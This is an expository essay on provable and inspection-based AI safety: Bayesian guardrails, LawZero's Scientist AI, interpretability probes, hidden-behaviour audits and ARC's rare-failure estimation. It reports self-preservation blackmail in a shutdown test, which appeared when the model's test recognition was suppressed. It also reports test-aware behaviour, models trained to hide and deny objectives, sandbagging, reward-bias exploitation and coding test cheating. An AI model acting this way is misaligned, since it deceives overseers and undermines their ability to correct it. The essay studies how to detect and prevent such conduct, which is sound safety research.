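The most important assumption is that the true theory has a positive prior, because neither proof works without it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, one with a bias towards heads and one with an equal bias towards tails. The learner becomes almost certain of one theory, then almost certain of the other, and keeps switching forever. At the plant, if every theory on the list leaves out organic matter, even the highest probability of harm that any of them gives may be far too low.

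The theories also have to be countable, which means that someone could in principle number them. A reaction rate that can take any value between 0 and 1 gives uncountably many theories, and a smooth prior assigns each exact value a probability of zero. The chemist could round the rate to three decimal places, but then the list would probably not contain the exact truth. For many such cases, statisticians have proved that the posterior concentrates near the truth, but this is weaker than what these bounds need. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of notes by an outside commentator, describes the need for a countable list that contains the truth as the frontier of this research, not an embarrassment to it. That seems fair to the mathematics, but it doesn't help an operator who has to use the bound now.

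### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on both propositions in a simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten options, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. The agent knows each arm's ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The actual reward varies randomly around that average. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts with equal priors on all of them. It prefers arms with higher expected rewards and updates its posteriors after every reward.

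An episode lasts at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so pulling an arm that good causes an explosion about half the time. Harm therefore comes from the high rewards the agent is seeking, as when a company can raise its profits by taking risks with safety.

They compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an arm if its estimated probability of exploding is above a threshold C:

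- One uses the cautious theory of Proposition 3.3, although the data here are not i.i.d.
- One uses the most pessimistic theory kept under Proposition 4.5, for various values of α.
- One uses the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors.
- One "cheats" by using the true theory, which no real guardrail could know.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths when C was small. With C at 10 percent, it allowed many deaths, because small risks add up. A 10 percent risk at every step would give a 93 percent chance of dying within 25 steps. The average-based guardrail prevented all deaths at low thresholds. At higher thresholds, it allowed frequent deaths and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

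The results for the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every arm, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Rewards were higher, though at the 10 percent threshold early deaths began to reduce them. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α.

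This is weak evidence for the pessimistic rule. With 1,024 equally probable theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001, so the settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward probably came with no guarantee. When α was large, the estimates were too high more often than the theorem required, but most of the overestimates were for arms that weren't very dangerous. For arms with a true 50 percent chance of exploding, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

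The experiment was also an easy case, because the true theory was always on the list with the same prior as the others, and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly. It shows how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious when the assumptions hold. Testing the assumptions would require a world that someone else designed.

### Whether Bayesian methods add anything

In the 2024 exchange, Greenblatt doubted that the Bayesian part of Bengio's programme added much. He asked which prior the learner would use. If it was the prior implicit in neural networks, which favours whatever such networks tend to learn, he expected the result to be about as good as an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. If another prior was better, he didn't see why engineers couldn't train an ordinary network to have the same preferences.

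Skalse replied that ordinary training keeps only one hypothesis at a time, so a network can be confidently wrong in a new situation, whereas a Bayesian learner tracks the alternatives and might at least detect that they disagree. He thought ensembles should do this in principle but said they didn't seem to help very much in practice. Greenblatt asked why five samples from a posterior would do better than five networks. If the learner needed a million samples instead, he wondered how anyone could get anything done while being cautious with respect to all of them.

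If each network in an ensemble were a random draw from the posterior, five networks would have a 95 percent chance of including none that follows the organic-matter theory, one of the plant's three. It would take about 300 networks to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. An explicit Bayesian method calculates posteriors directly, so it would find the theory without depending on chance, provided that the theory is on its list.

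Skalse accepted that a Bayesian learner with a neural network's prior would, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble, but he suggested it might still have several advantages. It might need far less computing power than a sufficiently large ensemble, and it might be easier to prove theorems about. It might also be easier to ask about very unlikely events, such as the execution of one particular complex plan, and its prior might be easier to read or change. He said all of this was speculation until there was a concrete algorithm to analyse. Greenblatt thought only the readable prior would matter much, and pointed out that an ensemble of readable models would offer the same benefit without Bayesian methods.

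Greenblatt's deeper worry was that all the plausible theories might share an error. If most of them imitate what people would say about a case, sampling more of them won't produce an honest answer. If all of them are scheming, they may give the same false forecast. He thought people would have other good options if even a quarter of an ensemble weren't scheming, and he saw no reason why Bayesian sampling would produce non-scheming members when an ensemble didn't. Skalse agreed that there was no good reason to expect a posterior over agents to give much weight to ones that don't scheme, but he replied that the world model isn't supposed to be an agent.

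The theorems can't settle this dispute because they assume that the list contains an honest and correct theory with a reasonable prior, and Greenblatt feared that it might not. If it does, then by Proposition 4.5 that theory will probably be kept, however many others share an error. The two men disagreed about whether a list of neural networks contains such a theory. A chemist can make it more likely that the plant's list contains one by writing an organic-matter theory and adding it, but this works because the chemist can read and understand the theory.

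### Open problems of the oracle

When Bengio and colleagues presented the paper on a forum, one of them, Matt MacDermott, expected readers to object that getting a Bayesian oracle is the hard part and might require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He agreed with this objection and thought Bengio probably would too. He described the ambition as a "safety case involving proofs", which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

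The paper's own list of open problems supports him. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over a large set of theories, so the researchers propose training a neural network to estimate them quickly, a method called amortised inference. They expect the estimates to approach the true posteriors as computing power grows, even without more data. But finding the set K is much harder than estimating the posteriors, and a guardrail would have to search for a cautious theory for every proposed action.

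A full theory of everything relevant to an action may also be too large to work with. People weighing a risky decision tend to tell partial stories about what could go wrong, and the researchers want bounds that need only such stories. Skalse made a similar point in the 2024 exchange, noting that someone who picks a random building has almost no chance of guessing its floor plan but can be nearly certain that it has a door. Similarly, a theory of the plant might need to cover only one reaction.

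The remaining problems are how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into a variable with a probability, how to limit needless blocking of actions, and how to account for errors in the network that estimates the bound. If a neural network calculates the posteriors, the method again depends on a black box. The theorem applies to an ideal learner, which the network may or may not resemble, and an agent that proposes actions could exploit any difference between them.

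### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, is working on Scientist AI, a predictor that would approximate the ideal learner. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the right training would make such a predictor honest and very unlikely to develop goals of its own. They worry that today's systems pick up unintended goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by learning to produce answers that people reward. They want a predictor that can model agents, including deceptive ones, without being an agent itself.

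The first step is to label the training data with one syntax for facts and another for claims, as in Bengio's earlier proposal. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record of what a source said and when, such as "an operator wrote on 3 May that organic matter was low".

The 2026 paper adds a rule to make the predictor consider whether a recorded claim is true. Whenever a record contains a claim, a second component, the Explainer, must propose that the claim is true as one possible explanation of the record. For the operator's note, it would have to propose "organic matter was low on 3 May". The predictor then estimates the probability of that statement and uses the estimate to help predict the record. The Explainer can also suggest other explanations, such as that the operator copied the previous day's entry.

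Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour facts over imitation, because one fact can explain many records. Low organic matter on 3 May would explain the note, a laboratory result and the absence of a breach. A model that only imitates speakers would need a separate explanation for each. They call this expectation an assumption and support it with informal arguments. They specify what the labelling process must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

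The second step is the training objective. The predictor Q receives a context x and a statement y, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the fixed set of n labelled records. The training loss must be zero when Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. "Honest" has a narrow meaning here. An honest predictor gives its best approximation to Pₙ, whatever the effects of the answer. Pₙ may itself be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

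The third step, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is to never reward, penalise or select a predictor in training because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including its own answers. But if its forecast of a breach leads to a costly shutdown, training must not penalise it for that cost.

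This rules out some ordinary practices, such as running two versions of the network for a year and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often, because a network can also score well by making the world more predictable. The plant would have to choose between the versions using a fixed set of past data. The outcomes of this year's forecasts could be added to the data for a later round of training, but only as ordinary records.

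### Forecasts that alter outcomes

A forecast of a breach may change what the operators do. Suppose the risk tonight is 30 percent without a warning, and the operators take more precautions when the forecast is higher, so publishing a forecast q reduces the risk to 0.30 − 0.5q. If the network publishes 30 percent, the risk falls to 15 percent and the forecast turns out too high. Only a forecast of 20 percent remains correct after publication, since 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

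Bengio and colleagues write this condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" marks an action that someone takes, as opposed to an event that someone observes. There may be no solution. If the operators stop dosing whenever the forecast is 10 percent or more, and stopping removes the risk, then a forecast of 30 percent makes the risk zero and a forecast of zero leaves it at 30 percent. There may also be several. A forecast that the town will run out of water could cause residents to fill their baths, so that both a forecast of 5 percent and a forecast of 90 percent would come true.

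Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so several different forecasts might each be correct if published. A predictor with a hidden preference could then choose the outcome without ever being wrong. In LawZero's design, the predictor only works out what would follow from each possible forecast. A separate program, the scaffold, chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the scaffold publishes one that comes close.

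Bengio and colleagues use a small example to show what consequence invariance would prevent. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. The probability that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the counter toward +10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the counter was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above, while remaining perfectly calibrated.

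The formal definition of consequence invariance uses the symmetry between left and right. Before the counter starts moving, nothing in the prior distinguishes a future from its mirror image. An invariant predictor must treat the two alike, so if it pushes the counter right at −5, it must push equally hard to the left at +5. A predictor that steers towards +10 pushes right at both points, so it is not invariant.

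A predictor that steers towards zero would pass, though, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, and there may be none between a future in which the town has clean water and one in which it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they haven't analysed how strong the protection is in general. They also require only that training treat mirror-image predictors alike, not that the finished predictor be fully invariant, since any real predictor will make some lopsided errors.

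### Why coordinated deception should be rare

Even if training never rewards deception, it might produce a deceptive predictor by chance. The main theorem of the paper concerns this possibility. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using its answers, with a guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers at all. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss. The theorem is

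Pr[training produces a dangerous predictor] ≤ C × R

at every step of training. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise the fraction in a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, and the strength of the bound depends on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make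 all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). The argument for a small C is that no training signal favours this tiny group. Deception also makes a predictor less accurate, since every false answer about harm differs from Pₙ and adds to the loss.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument that R is small relies on something like independence, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A network that ignores organic matter will underestimate the risk of every dose in muddy water. In an extreme case, a predictor would give every statement the same probability. Its forecast of harm would be the same whether or not the chatbot's reply goes out, so a guardrail that compares the two forecasts would approve all 10,000 replies without the predictor having to coordinate its errors.

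A predictor that poor would have a high loss, so training should soon move past it. But R is the largest fraction in any band, so even one high-loss band with a large fraction could make the bound useless. An appendix gives a finer version that treats each band separately. It also includes the caveat that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter for harm hardly affect the loss. That could easily be true of rare harms, since few training questions concern them, so the paper requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about safety.

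### Assumptions and exclusions

The argument shares the main assumption of the 2024 bounds, that the prior includes a correct causal model of the world. It also assumes that the data are informative enough to identify the important causes, that nobody selected the data to steer the result, and that future events will follow mechanisms that already operated in the past. At the plant, the last assumption would hold for a flood if the same reactions occur at all water levels, but the records might contain nothing about how a new supplier's chemical behaves.

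Another assumption is that Pₙ would itself be safe to use behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, which is under the limit, and the effects add up, then 100 answers make the odds about 150 times as high and raise a risk of 0.1 percent to about 13 percent.

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, hostile queries, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that others build on top of the predictor from their safety argument. They also exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That may be true of safety from hidden goals, but the plant's operators have more reason to fear a network that has never learned about organic matter,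 and the theorem doesn't cover that network's errors.

They also say that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and the predictor has to give those words probabilities consistent with its conclusion, so a false explanation should usually increase the loss. But the network could still have knowledge in its weights that it never puts into words.

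The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that the claim that R is small is false, but finding none would not prove it, because a group as rare as the argument requires would never appear in a sample. Researchers could also ask a predictor about the same statement in both syntaxes, once as a fact and once as someone's claim, and check that the answers differ when they should.

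*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that no theorem about a training objective can rule out someone building an agent around the finished predictor. Experiments can't answer this objection. Bengio and colleagues accept it, and their own design relies on scaffolds to take actions. They want the goals of any such agent to be written in code that people can read, but that would help only if the agent's builders agree to do it.

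### A demand on training

LawZero's proposal in one sense offers trust without interpretability, because nobody has to read the predictor's weights. That trust depends instead on how developers train the model. They have to label the data correctly, choose a broad prior, use a loss that only Pₙ can minimise, and keep the consequences of the model's answers out of training. An auditor could check some of this in the training code and records, such as by looking for steps that select a network by its results in use. Bengio and colleagues say that the formal version of consequence invariance is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour alone.

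The operators of the water plant therefore can't apply this argument to a finished network they bought. They would need the seller's training records, and the network would also have to come from a process quite unlike the usual one. They can use the simpler idea behind Proposition 4.5 today. A chemist could write down a dozen theories of how the contaminant forms, including some pessimistic ones, give each a fair prior and update them with the plant's log. The operators could then block any dose that is too risky under any surviving theory, even if the network's forecast is "safe". This would protect them against any error in the network's forecasts that at least one of the chemist's theories avoids.

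## What can be learned by inspecting the model's internals

The water plant's operators may not be able to find out how a seller trained a network, but if they have a copy, they can examine its weights and activations. The weights stay fixed, and the activations are the numbers each layer computes as the network turns a particular input into a forecast.

People use "inspection" to mean three activities. The simplest is to ask the model for its forecast. Skalse's claim that it would be easy to tell whether a black-box predictor "thinks" harm would occur requires only this. A harder one is to read selected information from the activations, such as whether the network represents organic matter in the river as high or low. The hardest is to understand the computation well enough to predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried. The table shows how far each activity could reveal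 the four ways a forecast of "safe" can be wrong.

| Fault | Asking for the forecast | Reading selected information | Understanding the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network lacks information or has learned the wrong pattern | only by comparing forecasts with outcomes | sometimes, if people know which variable to look for | yes |
| It contains the right answer but reports another | rarely | yes, if people can decode the answer | yes |
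| It behaves differently in tests and in use | no | sometimes, if it represents the difference | yes |
| Something outside it searches for its errors | only if testers search as hard | seldom | yes, if the account is complete |

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a precise version of the most demanding standard. Let z be the model's internal state and dyn(z) its next internal state. The model is physically interpretable if there is a translation v, from internal states to physical quantities, such that for every z

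v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

where dyn_phys describes how the physical quantities really change. Suppose an internal state translates to 6 milligrams of organic matter per litre, and the real chemistry would leave 5 an hour later. The model's next internal state must then translate to 5. This is a very strong condition, since it requires the model to be correct as well as readable. Peper and colleagues found no existing world model that fully met it.

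### Reading one variable with a linear probe

Suppose the plant's engineers want to know whether the network tracks organic matter, which is not among its inputs. The laboratory has measured organic matter on 500 past days. The engineers run the network on the records for those days and save the activations from one layer, which gives them a list of numbers, x, for each day. They then fit a linear probe, a small separate model that estimates the variable from the activations:

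P(organic matter is high) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe sets w and b and leaves the network unchanged. The engineers then test the probe on days they did not use to fit it. If the probe is usually right on those days, the activations contain information about organic matter.

The network may still not use that information. If organic matter is usually high in warm weather, the probe could predict it from activations that only encode the temperature. Even an untrained network passes on some of its input, so the engineers should fit the same kind of probe to a copy with random weights and measure how much less accurate that probe is.

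A causal intervention is a better test of whether the network uses the information. Suppose that on one day w·x + b equals 1, so the probe gives a 73 percent probability that organic matter is high. The engineers shift the activations along w until w·x + b equals −1 and the probability is 27 percent, then run the remaining layers to get a new forecast. If less organic matter should make a breach less likely, and the forecast falls by about the right amount, the network probably uses the information. If the forecast doesn't change, the network probably doesn't use it, at least not in the form the probe detects. The engineers should also try random shifts of the same size, because any large disturbance might change the forecast.

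### Board positions in a network trained on moves

Researchers developed these methods partly on Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. When they excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02 percent, so the network could not have relied on memorised games.

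They then tried to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent for an untrained network. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, was wrong about as few as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. They also altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it used its representation of the board to predict moves.

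The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" has to fit two opposite patterns. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, could edit the network's representation of the board almost perfectly by shifting activations in the directions found with such probes.

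A failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. If the plant's engineers can't decode the amount of organic matter, the network may still represent a related quantity, such as the speed of a reaction.

### Many local rules

A network can also represent the board accurately but compute it with unreliable methods. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined how an eight-layer Othello network works out the position. The network seemed to combine many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone plays at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. This rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers then have to correct the error.

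The researchers also found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detected a group of patterns that make a particular move legal. Such neurons in three of the later layers covered 75 percent of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal in Othello. But when they switched off pattern neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the matching move fell by only 1.5 percent on average, so other parts of the network presumably contribute a good deal.

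They could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports mild evidence that single neurons do not carry out readable rules, though its author tested only a narrow set of rules. A reader of the interim report pointed out that this kind of network can't feed a board it has computed back into its early layers to calculate the next one. Local rules may therefore be close to the best it can do, and a network with a different design might learn a more compact algorithm.

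If the network works this way, its board could be right in almost every game but wrong in a rare position where several rules fail together. The researchers suggest that this may explain its occasional illegal moves. At the plant, a probe that reads organic matter correctly on 500 ordinary days might fail during a flood because the network's way of estimating organic matter no longer works. The engineers therefore have to test the probe in new conditions, just as they test the forecasts.

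Local rules also count against the hope of reading a whole world model at once. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that someone could do this after working out the format in which the model stores concepts. It expects an advanced AI's world model would probably store concepts people recognise in a consistent format, because many other parts of the system would need to use them. The essay is openly speculative, and it mentions contrary evidence from existing language models. When researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower changed but its answers about Rome did not start to mention the tower, whereas a consistent store of facts would have updated both.

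### Recovering an answer that a model does not give

Greenblatt worried most about a model that contains the right answer and reports a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such models deliberately. They started with eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each one for each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, making 96 models in all. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

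"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests linear probes on models finetuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt, but not when "Alice" does. The researchers fitted the probes to activations from "Alice" prompts and then applied them to "Bob" prompts. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same for "Alice" prompts, so a probe could learn to read either one. This is the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the correct answer, even when the model gave the wrong one. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's answer. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on "Alice" prompts as at any other layer. The best type of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in ranking score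 (AUROC) between untruthful and truthful contexts.

In a harder test, they fitted the probes only to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The share of the gap a probe recovered was

(probe's ranking score − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53)

On this test, a probe that predicted Bob's answers scored 0.53, and reading the correct answers to hard questions from Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best type of probe scored 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Excluding two question sets where the gap was too small to measure well, the share it closed ranged from 40 percent on science questions to 92 percent on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere.

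These results depended on having easy cases with trustworthy answers. Two of the methods can fit a probe without labels by finding a direction in which a statement and its negation get opposite values. They recovered 54 percent of the gap when the researchers fitted them to Alice's easy questions, but only 15 and 36 percent when they used all of the questions. Both methods also needed some labels to identify which end of the direction meant "true".

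Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a ranking score of 0.95. A detector with that score might catch 85 percent of untruthful answers and flag 10 percent of truthful ones. If 20 out of 2,000 answers were untruthful, it would flag 17 of those and 198 truthful answers. Such detectors gave inconsistent results in the later tests by Johnston and colleagues.

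The experiment also favoured the probes, because the researchers had trained every model to give correct answers in one context, and a single name determined which context applied. The plant's dirty sensor is a harder case, because a probe fitted to days when the sensor was clean might track either the sensor's output or the true level. To tell which, the engineers need some days when a laboratory found a dangerous level that the sensor missed. With enough of those days, they could also correct the training labels.

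### Audits for hidden behaviour

A probe requires people to choose a variable in advance. Some recent experiments instead test whether an auditor can discover what a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They could recover the word either by clever prompting or by reading the activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and others trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it. In every setting, the most effective techniques relied on prefilling, which doesn't require access to the internals. The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, and the model continues it.

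The largest comparison is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each time it could make ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

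With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Its best tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0 percent. The tools that read or altered the target's activations were all less effective. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against disclosure. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

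One of these tools, honesty steering, shifts the activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It often made the models produce false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. An operator who used such a tool on the plant's predictor might reject a sound network.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One tool found internal features related to competitive programming in a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating.

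These success rates are hard to translate into assurance. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results give no false alarm rate for harmless models, and the scoring did not penalise the nine or ten wrong guesses. Some of the hidden behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour their makers had described. The paper's method, which retrains a limited number of parameters, worked on all 7, but models that show a behaviour clearly are probably easier to audit.

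Access to the internals may matter more for other kinds of concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which human auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. In another exercise, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective.

### Models that recognise tests

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a tool for finding concepts that a language model has represented but not put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, it calculates

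word scores = W × J × h

where h is the list of activations at one layer. J is the average effect that a small change in h has on the final layer, at that point in the text or later, across 1,000 sample texts. W is the model's own table for converting the final layer into a score for each word or part of a word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, even if it doesn't produce them this time.

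The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens returned words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the activations. With those directions removed, the model identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

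This is direct evidence that a clean test record can depend on a model recognising the test. If the 180 runs had been independent, the 3/n rule would have put the blackmail rate below 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. The rate was 7 percent when the signs of recognition were removed. The rate in real use may differ, because altering the activations may have had other effects. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, and its reasoning gave ethical grounds.

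Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, and the lens detected this objective too. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on all three kinds of prompt, even ordinary arithmetic questions, but never in a comparison model without the objective. The lens therefore raised no false alarms in this test, but the test covered only two words and one comparison model, and the researchers already knew which words to look for. In a different model, trained to cheat on coding tasks, words related to deception appeared on ordinary coding prompts but not on other prompts, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed them.

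The researchers do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and they cannot interpret some of its readings. They also found that well-practised, automatic computations can bypass the representations the lens reads, so it could miss a harmful habit.

The plant's engineers can't use the lens because their network has no vocabulary, but they can look for the same problem with a probe. Test records are complete, but live records have gaps. If a probe can distinguish the two kinds of record using the network's activations, the engineers can shift live activations towards the test pattern and see whether the forecasts change. A large change would be a reason to doubt that the test results apply to live use.

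### How much assurance inspection can give

For several years, many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would let them understand a network, not just read selected information from it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. People then try to name the features. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They raised the agent's success against one model from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two black-box tools raised it to 15. In 2025, Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on these features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and they gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

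Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that inspection is unlikely to be a highly reliable way to detect deception in very capable systems. He thought the same of black-box methods, but still recommended inspection as one of several layers of defence. According to Mallen and colleagues, an imperfect layer can help because a probe no more accurate than the model's own answers is still useful if it makes different mistakes.

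Suppose the plant's network misses 10 of the 100 breaches that proposed changes would cause over ten years. A probe that catches 60 percent of the missed breaches and flags 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless changes would reduce the misses to 4 but raise nearly 500 false alarms. The operators might well accept this, because a chemist could review one extra proposal a week.

A probe would not be enough for a harm that must never happen, because it can miss cases in which the network is wrong. By the 3/n rule, the engineers would need to test the probe on about 3,000 such cases, with no misses, to show that its miss rate is below 0.1 percent. Researchers can create these cases by planting faults, as in AuditBench, but a tool that finds planted faults may not find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant faults may leave traces that are unusually easy to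 read.

Fully understanding the computation would remove this need for examples, but partly understanding it might not. If engineers can explain the network's forecasts in 99.9 percent of cases, and one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, every catastrophic proposal could fall within the 0.1 percent they can't explain. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, people can build some networks with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

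The operators can therefore send additional proposals to the chemist when a probe reads high organic matter but the network forecasts "safe". They should not let a reassuring probe reading overrule a forecast of harm or replace a laboratory test.

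## Estimating rare failures from the weights

People may never understand a large network well enough to explain what it does in the rare cases that matter. Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and other researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to do without an explanation that people can read. They want an algorithm that calculates from a network's weights how often the network will fail, even if nobody has ever seen it fail.

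ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview, describes the plan. While training a model, developers would record each piece of structure it gains. They would turn this record into "advice" for an algorithm called an estimator. The estimator would use the advice, the weights and a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The developers would then adjust the model until that probability was acceptably small.

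ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how using structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating that directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three separate probabilities takes only about 3 million. This shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

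People don't need to understand the advice, because only the estimator has to use it. The advice could be as long as the network and just as hard to read.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there is a "mechanistic" estimator at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. For every tolerance ε, the estimator has to satisfy

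running time ≤ constant × time for one run of the network ÷ ε²

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

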